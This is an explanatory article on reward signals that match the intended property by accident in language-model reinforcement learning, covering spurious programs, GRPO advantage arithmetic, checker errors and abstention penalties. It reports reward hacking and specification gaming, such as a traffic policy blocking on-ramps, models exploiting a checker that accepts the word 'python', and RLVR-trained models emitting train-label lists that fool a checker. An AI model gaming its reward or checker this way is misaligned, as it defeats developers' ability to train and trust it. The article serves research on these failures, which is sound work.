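# Reward signals that match the intended property only by accident in AI training

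## What it means for a reward to match by accident

Reinforcement learning scores an AI system's outputs and adjusts the system to make high-scoring outputs more common. Developers use it to train language models to solve mathematics problems, write code and follow instructions. They want the outputs to have an intended property, such as sound reasoning or working code, but training requires a numerical score, so they build a reward signal to stand in for that property. Sometimes the signal gives the right verdict for reasons unrelated to the property. A derivation with a broken step can end in the correct answer, and a faulty program can print the expected output on the one input tested. Training strengthens whatever earned the reward, even if the output lacked the intended property.

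### Training by reward

Researchers call the model being trained the policy. They treat it as a probability distribution over outputs, because for a given task it produces some outputs often and others rarely. A rollout is one complete attempt at the task, sampled from the policy. Each rollout receives a reward, often 1 for success and 0 for failure, and a training algorithm then changes the policy to make rollouts with above-average reward more likely.

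The reward can come from a checker, a reward model, or people who score outputs directly. A checker is a fixed program that, for instance, compares a final answer with an answer key or runs code against a test suite. Developers train a reward model on human or other judgements and use its output as the reward. Any of these sources can provide an outcome reward, which depends only on the final result, or a process reward, which also depends on the steps towards it.

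Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is training on rewards that a checker computes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in such rewards, reports that the term came from a training recipe called Tülu 3, that the model DeepSeek-R1 popularized the approach, and that most open reasoning models now rely on it. The rewards are cheap and need no human annotation, and many researchers assumed they would be hard to game.

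Outcome and process rewards can differ for the same rollout. *Cliff* (2026) describes a training method in which a teacher model judges a student model's reasoning on mathematics problems. The teacher's verdicts matched those of an automatic answer check in 85% to 90% of cases. The teacher rejected some responses that passed the check, as one would expect if some correct answers rest on bad reasoning. But part of the gap is probably due to teacher error, since one of the teacher models matched the check less often and seems to have been a poorer judge.

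### The medal table

*Learning to Generalize from Sparse and Underspecified Rewards* (Agarwal, Liang and colleagues, 2019) gives a small example of a correct result earning a reward by luck. The policy receives a question and a data table, and must write a short program that finds the answer in the table. The table lists nations at a sporting event by rank, with their gold and silver medals, and the question asks which nation won the most silver. The United States won 12 and China 11, so the checker gives a reward of 1 to any program that returns "USA".

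Three different programs do so. One picks the row with the most silver medals, another the row with the most gold, and the third the row with the best rank. The programs can then be run again with China's silver count raised from 11 to 13.

| Program picks the nation with | Result on the original table | Reward | Result with 13 silvers for China | Still right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| most silver | USA | 1 | China | yes |
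| most gold | USA | 1 | USA | no |
| best rank | USA | 1 | USA | no |

Only the first program answers the question. Agarwal and colleagues call this kind of reward "underspecified" because it does not distinguish purposeful from accidental success.

Not every alteration separates the sound program from the other two. If the extra medals had gone to Germany, raising it from 2 silvers to 4, all three programs would still have returned the right nation. Because the table ranks nations by gold, no change to the silver column can separate the second program from the third. The answer key also has to change, because a checker that still expected "USA" after China's count rose would reject the one sound program and reward the other two.

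### Two levels of accident

In the medal example, the checker correctly accepted the answer, but the output was right by luck, because picking the gold leader would not reliably yield the silver leader. Such a rewarded output is a lucky success. In reasoning tasks, the usual form is the flawed positive, a correct final answer reached through at least one invalid step. Multiple-choice questions produce flawed positives easily, since a blind guess among four options is correct a quarter of the time. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) models the chance of a right choice after wrong reasoning as a mixture of such guessing and a systematic preference, which grows when the wrong options are easy to eliminate.

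The reward signal itself can also match by accident. Suppose a developer replaces the answer key with a rule that gives a reward of 1 whenever the output names the nation in the table's first row. On the original medal table, the rule rewards only "USA", as the key does. If the first-row nation happens to lead in silver on every table in the training set, the rule and the key agree on the whole set, even though the rule doesn't use the silver column. The match is accidental because the signal agrees with the intended property on the cases seen but does not depend on it.

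An accident can occur at either level without occurring at the other. Under the first-row rule, the program that picks the most silver gets the reward with a correct method, so only the signal's match is accidental. Under a proper answer key, the program that picks the most gold succeeds by luck, even though the signal tracks the answer.

### Why a tally of verdicts cannot show it

The ordinary way to assess a reward signal is to count how often it is right, which takes a table with four cells.

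| | Property present | Property absent |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded | correct acceptance | false positive |
| Not rewarded | false negative | correct rejection |

On the training tables, the answer key and the first-row rule both score perfectly in this exercise. Every case is a correct acceptance or a correct rejection, and both signals produce identical counts, so the counts can't be used to tell which signal depends on the property.

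The count leaves out lucky successes for a related reason. If the intended property is a correct answer, the program that picks the most gold belongs in the same cell as the program that picks the most silver. Gupta and Joshi point out that a developer can choose a different property, and that if the reward should reflect valid reasoning, a correct answer reached through flawed steps becomes a false positive. But someone then has to know that the gold program is wrong to move it to the other cell, and the reason for calling it wrong is that it would fail on a different table.

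Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that without outside labels, the training record cannot be used to tell whether a checker accepts incorrect responses. They assume the checker accepts every correct response, and compare a case where everything it accepts is correct with one where some of it is wrong. Training uses prompts, responses, rewards and quantities computed from these, and correctness affects it only through the reward. The record therefore has the same probability distribution in both cases, so any alarm that uses only the record must go off as often when there are no errors as when there are. Logging gradients or the policy's parameters does not help.

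The proof is a worst-case result because it covers every assignment of correctness that fits the rewards. A person who audits the responses can use knowledge that the proof excludes, and Moya and colleagues show that such audits can guide a correction. Audits fill in the columns, but an audit of the original medal tables would still find no difference between the answer key and the first-row rule. Telling them apart requires asking what the reward would have been if the case had been different. To test a signal, one changes a case so that the property appears or disappears and checks whether the reward changes too. To test an output, one keeps the method fixed, changes the case, and checks whether the result is still right.

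### Noise, reward hacking and goal misgeneralization

Accidental matches differ from random scoring errors, though the two are easy to confuse. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines random noise as error that, given the correct verdict, does not depend on the task or the output. Suppose that 40% of verdicts flip at random. Correct outputs then earn 0.6 on average and incorrect ones 0.4, so the signal still depends weakly on correctness. An accidental match may agree with correctness perfectly without depending on it at all. A random flip can also reward a wrong output, but that output may well lose the reward if it is scored again. The program that picks the most gold, by contrast, earns its reward every time it is scored on the original medal table.

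Policies can learn despite considerable random noise in their rewards. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, and the model Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.85% without flips. Another model, Llama-3.1-8B, collapsed when 30% were flipped. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found no safe level of wrong labels, with measurable losses at 20% to 30%. As Gupta and Joshi note, its wrong labels were the model's own wrong answers, so the errors matched what the policy already tended to produce and were not random.

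Reward hacking, also called specification gaming, means exploiting a flaw in the reward signal. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward was the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised the bottom face without stacking the block.

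An accidental match turns into reward hacking when training moves the policy away from the behaviour on which the signal and the intended property agreed. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) builds its definition of reward hacking on this step. It starts from a base policy, meaning some ordinary way of behaving, and requires the proxy (the reward signal) to correlate with the true reward in the situations that this policy reaches. Hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did. In the paper's traffic simulation, the true reward was the negative of total commute time and the proxy was average vehicle speed. The two went together under normal driving, but only because human drivers hardly ever park on a highway on-ramp. A policy trained on speed had its cars block the on-ramps, so highway traffic flowed freely while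 the cars behind them stood still. The true reward fell from about −2,280 under the base policy to about −57,380.

A checker that rarely accepts wrong answers at the start of training can still ruin a model's performance. Egashira and colleagues trained models on decimal sums with a checker altered to accept any output containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the models mostly kept their correct reasoning and put the word in front, and true performance levelled off below that of training with an unaltered checker. When it was "python", the models learned to write Python-like code followed by an arbitrary number, and true performance fell to nearly zero. Collapse was possible even when the initial false-positive rate was very low, so measuring that rate before training would have given little warning.

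In goal misgeneralization, the reward is correct but the policy learns a different goal that fits the training tasks equally well. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training, it could earn reward by following another agent, the expert, which visited them in that order. When the researchers replaced the expert with an agent that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the trained agent still followed it and collected negative reward.

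The reward in that case made no errors, in training or afterwards. The learned behaviour matched by accident, because following the expert coincided with visiting the spheres in order for as long as the expert was reliable. The same can happen in the medal example. If the nation with the most gold also leads in silver on every training table, a policy can learn to look up gold whenever a question mentions silver, even though the answer key rewards only right answers. It then fails on the first table where another nation, such as China, leads in silver. This is goal misgeneralization if the developers wanted the reward to check for right answers, since it did so without error. If they wanted it to check for programs that express the question, the reward was flawed, because it had accepted wrong programs from the start.

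### From spurious programs to RLVR

The idea comes from semantic parsing, which translates ordinary language into formal queries or programs. Writing the correct program for each training question takes a lot of work, so researchers often supplied only the answer and let the system search for programs that produced it. In *Inferring Logical Forms From Denotations*, Pasupat and Liang (2016) called programs that reach the right answer by coincidence "spurious". In one example, the system must find where an athlete last finished first. The answer is Thailand, but a program that picks the row with the longest finishing time also returns Thailand. For each question, their search found an average of about 25,000 programs that gave the right answer.

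To remove spurious programs, Pasupat and Liang shuffled the contents of each table to make "fictitious worlds" and asked crowd workers to answer the original question on five of them. They then discarded any program whose output differed from the workers' answers. This eliminated every candidate for 11.3% of the questions tested and removed the correct programs for another 9%, partly through annotation errors. On the remaining questions, it removed 92.1% of the spurious programs.

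In *From Language to Programs*, Guu, Pasupat and colleagues (2017) framed the problem as reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a program that produces the right result and 0 otherwise, and analysed how training updates favour spurious programs. In one example, the instruction tells the man in the yellow hat to move to the left of the woman in blue. A program that moves whoever wears a red shirt to position 1 also leaves everyone in the right place, but a model rewarded for it would learn that "yellow hat" means "red shirt". They found that an average of at least 1,600 programs per example produced the right result, and almost none of them captured the meaning of the instructions.

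RLVR uses the same kind of reward on a much larger scale, often on outputs that are harder to test. Researchers can rerun a program on an altered table, but they can't rerun a page of mathematical reasoning on an altered problem. Giving the model the altered problem produces a new rollout, which is evidence about the policy more than about the original output.

Some RLVR tasks still ask for something executable. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave models descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and asked for a logical rule that separates them, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". A checker that only tests whether the labels are correct also accepts a list stating that train 0 is eastbound and train 1 is westbound. Renaming the trains exposes the list, because "train 0" no longer refers to anything, while a rule about red cars still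 works. In this test, the RLVR-trained models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 family, produced such lists, and the models without RLVR training produced none.

That comparison doesn't show what caused the difference, so Helff and colleagues also trained two copies of one model with different checkers. With the checker that tested labels on the original trains, the reward diverged from the score on renamed trains midway through training, and the gap kept widening. With the checker that renamed the trains first, the gap stayed near zero. The evidence covers only one family of logic puzzles, but it links the shortcut in those puzzles to what the checker didn't test.

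## How a training update treats a lucky success

Training strengthens a method of answering when its rewards compare well with those of other attempts at the same task. One update can therefore reinforce a lucky success even if many updates weaken the method that produced it. The effect depends on the training algorithm. Most RLVR systems use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), as DeepSeek-R1 did, or a close variant.

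### One update, step by step

GRPO samples a group of rollouts for one task. For example, it might sample eight rollouts for a mathematics problem, with a checker that gives 1 for a final answer that matches the key and 0 for any other. If three of the eight match, the mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48. GRPO subtracts the mean from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of about +1.29 and each incorrect one about −0.77. The algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make the correct rollouts more probable and the incorrect ones less probable, in proportion to their advantages.

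The advantages in a group always add up to zero, so only differences between rollouts matter. Adding a constant to every reward, or doubling every reward, leaves the advantages unchanged. If all eight rollouts earn the same reward, whether 0 or 1, every advantage is zero and the task contributes nothing to the update.

Suppose one of the three correct rollouts reached the correct answer by luck. It receives an advantage of +1.29 like the other two, because the calculation doesn't include the reasoning. But its method will come up again in later groups and will often fail, and each failure receives a negative advantage. Over many updates, whether the method becomes more common depends on its average advantage.

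### When sound reasoning wins on average

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, formalized this averaging in a theorem. They split rollouts by whether the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, is correct. A correct chain contains the necessary and accurate logic that leads to the right answer. Let p be the share of rollouts with a correct chain, α the probability that a correct chain ends in the right answer, and β the probability that an incorrect one does.

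Wen and colleagues' main assumption is that α exceeds β, which they attribute to the knowledge and logic a model picks up in pre-training. They also assume that the rewards in a group are not all equal, and that the group is large enough for its mean and standard deviation to be close to their expected values.

If a fraction p of rollouts are sound, and sound rollouts earn α on average while unsound ones earn β, the mean reward is μ = pα + (1 − p)β. The expected advantage of a sound rollout is (α − μ)/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Substituting for μ gives (1 − p)(α − β)/σ, which is positive because α > β. The same steps give −p(α − β)/σ for unsound rollouts, which is negative. Wen and colleagues conclude that updates make sound reasoning more probable, even though the reward depends only on the answer.

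The theorem can hold even when most rewarded rollouts are unsound. In a hypothetical case, 20% of rollouts are sound, and the probability of reward is α = 0.9 for sound rollouts and β = 0.3 for unsound ones. The mean reward is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42, and the standard deviation is about 0.49. Unsound rollouts make up 57% of the rewarded ones (0.24 out of 0.42), yet their expected advantage is about −0.24, compared with about +0.97 for sound rollouts. The update still favors sound reasoning because it also counts failures, and out of every 100 rollouts, 56 are unsound failures and only 2 are sound ones.

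### Checking the reasoning as well as the answer

Wen and colleagues tested the idea on a finding that seemed to count against RLVR. Researchers often report Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts at a problem ends in the right answer. Earlier work had found that models trained with RLVR beat the base models they started from at K = 1, but that the base models overtook them as K grew. One explanation was that RLVR only makes a model quicker to find solutions it could already reach.

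Another explanation is luck. Given hundreds of attempts at a problem with a short numerical answer, a weak model may hit the answer without solving the problem. One problem in the paper asked about a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola. The base model wrongly assumed that the rhombus was a square and misplaced the point where its diagonals cross, but still got the correct answer, 480.

To exclude lucky successes, Wen and colleagues introduced CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. They had another model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, judge each chain of reasoning three times, and reported results under strict, lenient and majority rules for combining the verdicts. They compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which its developers had trained from that base on about 17,000 mathematics problems using a GRPO-style recipe. On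 two years of AIME, an American mathematics competition, the base model caught up with the trained model on Pass@K, which checks only the answer, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K at every K up to 1,024.

The gap was smaller on two easier benchmarks and absent on Minerva, which contains many physics problems unlike the training data. For a smaller model that had already learned from a stronger model's reasoning, further RLVR on mathematics produced no clear gain at large K, even by the new metric.

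The result also depends heavily on the judge. Wen and colleagues inspected cases by hand and agreed with the errors the judge found, but they acknowledge that the rise may instead reflect the policy learning to write chains in which this judge finds no errors. A trained model's tidier prose could account for part of the gap.

Their own reproduction of the training run shows where the theorem's mechanism stops working. The share of chains judged correct rose from the first steps, as the theorem predicts. After 400 steps, almost every rollout on most training questions had the right answer, but on the median question of this kind, the judge accepted the reasoning behind only about 70% of the correct answers. By then α and β were both close to 1 on these questions, so the gap between them, which drives the improvement, had closed. When every answer in a group is right, every advantage is zero,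 so further training on the answer alone could not remove the remaining reasoning errors.

### A shortcut hidden in the average

The assumption that α exceeds β is mild, since sound reasoning seldom ends in a wrong answer. The theorem's greater weakness is that it treats all unsound reasoning as one class. β averages over every unsound method the policy uses, and some of those methods may reach the right answer much more often than others.

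This example keeps the earlier invented numbers but splits the unsound 80% of rollouts into two groups. A shortcut used in 30% of all rollouts succeeds 60% of the time, and the other 50% of rollouts succeed 12% of the time. β is still 0.3 and the mean reward 0.42, so the theorem still applies. But the shortcut's expected reward of 0.6 is above the mean, so its expected advantage is positive and training reinforces it. The last two columns of the table show a possible later stage, when both the sound method and the shortcut have become more common. None of this arithmetic comes from Wen and colleagues.

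| Method | Success rate | Share at first | Advantage at first | Share later | Advantage later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning | 90% | 20% | +0.97 | 40% | +0.49 |
| Shortcut | 60% | 30% | +0.36 | 50% | −0.15 |
| Other unsound reasoning | 12% | 50% | −0.61 | 10% | −1.18 |

At the later stage the mean reward has risen to 0.67, above the shortcut's success rate, so training starts to make the shortcut less common. A shortcut that fails more often than sound reasoning can thus become more common early in training and less common later, provided that training lasts long enough and sound reasoning continues to succeed more often. β has risen from 0.3 to 0.52 because training removes the least successful habits first, so the shortcut now makes up most of the unsound rollouts. Wen and colleagues instead expect β to fall as training removes spurious habits, but they concede that their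 assumption can fail, and that training may then reinforce biases or false beliefs that happen to lead to correct answers.

A shortcut's advantage never turns negative if it succeeds as often as sound reasoning. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analyse how GRPO treats methods that earn the same reward. They model each task as a choice among a few recurring methods, and take the limit of large groups and small steps. In this model, the method that was most common at the start eventually crowds out the rest. A method's share of the successful rollouts grows if it exceeds the sum of the squares of all the methods' shares.

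Suppose a sound method supplies 40% of the successes and an equally reliable shortcut supplies 60%. The threshold is 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52, so the shortcut, at 0.60, grows and the sound method, at 0.40, shrinks, although both earn identical rewards. The more common method gains because of the form of the update. Rad and colleagues also give equations for a version that penalizes each step for moving the policy too far. Under those equations, two equally rewarded methods would keep their proportions, so that version doesn't favour the sound method either.

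### Hard tasks and small groups

A success gets the largest advantage when few other rollouts succeed. If one of eight rollouts succeeds, the mean reward is 1/8, and the success gets an advantage of √7, or about 2.65, while each failure gets about −0.38. If seven of the eight succeed, each success gets only about 0.38. A correct answer on a hard task can therefore get seven times the advantage of one on an easy task. The correct answer on the hard task is also more likely to be luck, because the model rarely produces sound solutions to tasks it can barely solve.

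Small groups make this worse. *F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) derives the probability that a group contains both successes and failures, and so produces an update, but has no example of some rare kind of correct solution. The same formula applies to sound solutions. Suppose 1% of rollouts on a task reason soundly and are right 90% of the time, while the rest are right 5% of the time. A group of eight then has about a 38% chance of a mixed result, and about a 31% chance of a mixed result with no sound success. So in roughly four out of five groups that produce an update, every success is lucky.

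The theorem still holds for this task in expectation. The rare sound rollouts have an expected advantage of about +3.6, compared with −0.04 for the unsound ones. But each task is sampled a limited number of times during training, and those samples may never include the sound solutions that the expectation depends on. Rad and colleagues point out that if a policy gives correct solutions zero probability, GRPO has nothing to amplify and the task stays unsolved.

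Updates can also make unsampled solutions less likely. Plyusov and colleagues showed that the total probability of correct answers can rise while the probability of correct answers outside the sample falls. In a simulation with 128,000 possible outputs, 10,000 of them correct, medium-sized groups of samples concentrated probability on the fewest correct outputs. Very small groups seldom produced an update, and very large ones sampled almost everything.

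Their remedy scales down the advantages on tasks where most rollouts succeed. With groups of eight rollouts, it raised one model's average Pass@256 on mathematics from 64.1% to 70.3%. But it also gives hard tasks relatively more influence on training, and a lucky success on a hard task is still reinforced almost as strongly as before. Pass@256 can't show whether this did harm, because it counts a correct answer reached by luck as fully correct.

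### Why short spurious programs come first

Guu and colleagues had found the same problem with spurious programs in semantic parsing. Their model learned from scratch and had to search for programs that earned reward. Both standard methods they examined, reinforcement learning and a likelihood-based method, searched mostly among programs to which the current model already assigned high probability. If the correct program had a low probability, the search missed it, so the update did not strengthen it and the next search missed it again. Spurious programs found early became more probable, so later searches found them more often.

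Some spurious programs start out more probable than the correct one because they are shorter. A model writes a program one token at a time, and each extra token multiplies the program's probability by another fraction, so even a model with no preference among tokens finds short programs far more often than long ones. In the paper's illustration, a short spurious program starts out about 100 times as probable as the longer correct one.

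Even a perfect search would not have solved the problem, because the update weights each rewarded program by its current probability. In this example, the spurious program gets about 99% of the weight and the correct one gets 1%, though both earn a reward of 1. The correct program might take many updates to catch up, or might never do so.

Guu and colleagues changed both the search and the update. Like ordinary beam search, their search keeps a fixed number of partial programs at each step, but it fills some of the places at random instead of always taking the most probable candidates. With 32 places, random choices raised accuracy on five-step instructions from 20.1% to 33.5% on Scene, the dataset with the most complex programs. Enlarging the ordinary search to 128 places lowered accuracy to 13.9%.

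The new "meritocratic" update spreads the push more evenly over the programs that earned reward, and an exponent sets how evenly. With an exponent of 1, the split stays at 99 to 1. At one half, it becomes about 91 to 9, and at 0, the two programs get equal shares. Equal shares raised accuracy on Scene from 33.5% to 42.4%, but on Tangrams, where programs are simpler, accuracy fell from 34.3% to 23.5%. Equal weighting helps while the model's preferences are poor but wastes information once they become reliable.

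On one training example, the older likelihood-based method put 89% of its probability on a single spurious program that referred to people by position. At test time, the model trained this way referred to people only by position, never by shirt or hat. The new method spread its probability over several rewarded programs, including correct ones, and the model learned to refer to people in all three ways.

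Guu and colleagues also noted that shared language across examples works against spurious programs. If many instructions mention a yellow hat, the correct reading of "yellow hat" earns reward on all of them, while the spurious readings differ from one example to the next. The updates toward the correct reading add up, and those toward spurious readings may cancel. This protects against coincidences confined to single tasks, but not against a shortcut that works across the training set, such as looking up gold medals to find the silver leader when the gold leader always leads in silver too.

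### Copying only the successes

Some methods train a model only on its successful attempts. STaR, which Zelikman and colleagues published in 2022, is an early example for language models. The model writes reasoning and an answer for each question, a filter keeps the attempts with correct answers, and the developers fine-tune the model to imitate those attempts, then repeat the process. Because the filter checks only the answer, the model learns to imitate flawed reasoning that reached a correct answer just as closely as it imitates sound reasoning.

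With the invented shares from the table, the filtered data would be 43% sound reasoning, 43% shortcut and 14% other unsound reasoning. A model that imitated this mixture perfectly would reason soundly more than twice as often as before, so filtering does favour methods that succeed more often. For one round with plenty of samples, training on the filtered data moves the model in the same average direction as a reinforcement learning update that does not subtract the mean. Guu and colleagues explain that subtracting a baseline of this kind makes an update less random without changing its expected value.

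The difference between GRPO and filtered imitation shows when samples are few. Suppose all eight rollouts on a task guess the answer and one is right. GRPO gives the correct rollout an advantage of +2.65 and each of the seven failures −0.38. These advantages cancel for anything all eight rollouts share, including the decision to guess, so the update reinforces only what distinguishes the correct one. Filtered imitation trains the model to reproduce the entire correct rollout, including the decision to guess, and discards the seven failures that would count against guessing.

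Training a model on correct-answer chains can help even when some of the reasoning is flawed. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on its own correct-answer chains, some of which presumably had flawed reasoning, and the resulting model began to guess less. When they instead used chains from the end of the DAPO run, the fine-tuned model nearly matched DAPO-Qwen-32B. Even among chains in which the judge had found errors, those from later in training worked better for fine-tuning, so a flawed chain from a well-trained policy may contain much worth copying.

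### Random and systematic checker errors

In the examples so far, the checker judged every answer correctly, and the luck was in the reasoning. Checkers also make mistakes, and their effect depends on whether they follow a pattern the policy can learn.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) analysed random checker errors. They assume that the checker accepts any wrong answer with one fixed probability and rejects any correct answer with another. If it accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones, correct answers earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.1. The gap in expected reward shrinks from 1 to 0.7, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate.

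Random errors of this kind shrink every difference in reward between methods by the same factor. In the earlier example, sound reasoning would earn 0.73 instead of 0.9, and the shortcut 0.52 instead of 0.6. Their advantages would fall from +0.97 to about +0.69 and from +0.36 to about +0.26. The order of the methods stays the same, so random error neither creates nor removes the shortcut's advantage.

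In Rad and colleagues' model of training, the gap between the advantages of correct and incorrect answers equals the same difference in rates divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. While the difference is positive, the policy moves towards correct answers and eventually performs as well as it would have with a perfect checker, though a difference of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps this takes. At zero, training drifts without direction, and below zero, it makes the policy worse. They tested this by training a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to write Python, with artificial errors added to the reward. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when the difference was positive and fell when it was negative, as predicted.

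Real training runs have limited budgets, and many use a penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point. Gupta and Joshi report that random errors also lower final performance under those conditions, by an amount that varies greatly between models.

An error tied to one strategy has a different effect. Suppose a checker's only mistake is to accept any output containing a certain phrase. If 30% of rollouts are correct and 1% are wrong but contain the phrase, the checker accepts only 1.4% of wrong answers. The difference between its acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers is 0.986, where 1 is perfect. Yet every output with the phrase earns a reward of 1, so it gets the same advantage as a correct answer, about +1.49. This also happens on tasks the policy cannot solve, where an output with the phrase may be the only success in its group and get the full advantage of 2.65. As outputs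 with the phrase become more common, the false-positive rate rises.

Gupta and Joshi make a similar distinction among the studies they survey. False positives that the policy can exploit lead to plateaus or collapse, while systematic errors that the policy cannot trigger lower accuracy gradually or do limited damage. By this account, replacing a fixed program with a model as judge is dangerous mainly when the policy can learn to produce some feature that fools the judge.

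Cai and colleagues found that patterned errors could do harm even when the checker accepted correct answers more often than wrong ones. In one experiment, the checker accepted 20% of wrong answers and rejected 5% of correct answers in standard formats but 45% in others, such as decimals. A fixed rule ensured that the same response to the same question always got the same verdict. The difference between the acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers was 0.75 for the standard formats and 0.35 for the others, and both should have allowed learning. But the model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks fell from 20.3% before training to 17.6% after.

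Two corrections, which both assume constant error rates, raised the average to about 31% and 32%. One rescales the rewards so that their expected values match true correctness. The other gives accepted outputs a small positive weight and rejected outputs a large negative one. If the checker rejects 20% of correct answers, the weights are +0.2 and −0.8. The updates from correct answers then cancel on average, and the policy learns by moving away from wrong answers. Because the corrections also bypass GRPO's normalization, the experiment doesn't show how much of the original harm came from the pattern in the errors. Neither addresses flawed positives, since both count any correct answer as a success.

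How often a trick is rewarded also matters. Egashira and colleagues had seen models collapse when the checker always accepted outputs containing the word "python", so they repeated the experiment with a checker that accepted such outputs only some of the time. When it accepted them 50% of the time, the models did not exploit the word, and training ran almost normally. The GRPO arithmetic suggests why: an output rewarded half the time has a positive advantage, on average, only while the mean reward is below one half. At 80%, learning was much slower but did not collapse completely. A Qwen model first headed towards collapse, began to recover after about 100 steps, and levelled off below the performance it would have reached with a sound checker.

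## Rewarding guesses and gambles

Even a checker that makes no mistakes rewards lucky guesses. If it gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, a blind guess among four options scores 0.25 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this kind of scoring helps explain why language models keep stating falsehoods with confidence. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and requested an answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Guessing is still the better policy under right-or-wrong scoring, because a random date is right about once in 365 times and an abstention always scores zero.

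However uncertain the model is, at least one answer has some chance of being right, so that answer's expected score is above 0. Abstaining scores 0, so it is never optimal. Giving the model a search engine doesn't change this, because guessing still has a higher expected score than abstaining when the search finds nothing.

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine score answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a 1-to-10 rubric under which "I don't know" may score below a fair answer that contains a falsehood. A model that always guesses when unsure will therefore outrank an otherwise identical model that admits its uncertainty. Benchmarks affect training only indirectly, through what developers try to improve, but RLVR often uses the same right-or-wrong score as the reward. Under GRPO, an abstention then gets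 the same negative advantage as a wrong answer whenever another rollout in its group succeeds.

### A penalty that makes abstaining worthwhile

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to subtract points for errors. Let p be the probability that an answer is right and c the penalty for a wrong one. Answering earns p − (1 − p)c on average, which is above 0 only if p exceeds c/(1 + c). Setting c = t/(1 − t) makes that threshold equal to t. For t = 0.5 the penalty is 1, for t = 0.75 it is 3, and for t = 0.9 it is 9. (Kalai and colleagues print 2 for t = 0.75, but a penalty of 2 would put the threshold at two thirds.)

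| Chance of being right | Average score, no penalty | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.25 | −0.5 | −2.0 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Some school examinations have long used such penalties. Kalai and colleagues add that each question's instructions should state the threshold. If the threshold is hidden, a model that answers more often does best under light penalties, and one that abstains more often does best under heavy penalties. If it is stated, one model can do best under all of them by answering only when its confidence exceeds the threshold. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioral calibration, and an auditor can test for it by comparing accuracy and error rates at different thresholds. They support the penalty only with arithmetic and did not train a model on it.

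How strongly the penalty discourages a method depends only on how often the method succeeds. The invented shortcut from the previous section, which is right 60% of the time, scores worse than abstaining when the penalty is 3, but a shortcut as reliable as sound reasoning would still be rewarded.

In GRPO, the penalty also has no effect until some rollouts abstain. If every rollout in a group answers, changing the rewards from 1 and 0 to 1 and −3 leaves the advantages unchanged. Suppose a group of eight contains one right guess, six wrong guesses and one abstention. With a penalty of 3, the abstention gets an advantage of about +1.38, compared with −0.38 under right-or-wrong scoring. The right guess still gets more, about +2.03, but the seven guesses average about −0.20. If a model never abstains, training can't reinforce abstention, so developers may first have to prompt or fine-tune the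 model to say "I don't know" some of the time.

### Learning from the episodes that paid

Luck can also come from the environment. Suppose option A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, while option B always gives 0.5. A learner that imitates only the episodes whose return (total reward) is 1 chooses A every time, because B never returns 1. Its average reward is 0.1, a fifth of what B gives. A learner that averages the returns from all episodes values A at 0.1 and B at 0.5, so it chooses B.

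*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) showed that a popular family of methods makes the first learner's mistake. The best-known member, Decision Transformer, trains a model on recorded episodes to predict each action from the situation and the return that followed. To use the model, one specifies a high return and takes the action it predicts. This works well in predictable environments, which included most of the benchmarks researchers had used until then.

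In the simplest example, the recorded episodes contain three actions equally often. The safe action always returns 1. One gamble returns 1 half the time but has an average return of −2.5, and the other gamble never returns exactly 1. Among the episodes that returned 1, two thirds took the safe action and one third took the first gamble. Given a target return of 1, a model that reproduces those proportions gets an average return of 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17, although the safe action would return 1 every time. More data doesn't fix this, because it only makes the model reproduce the proportions more exactly.

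Paster and colleagues proved that these methods reliably reach a goal only if selecting the episodes that reached it leaves the environment's probabilities unchanged. Selecting by return breaks this condition because the gamble always wins in the selected episodes.

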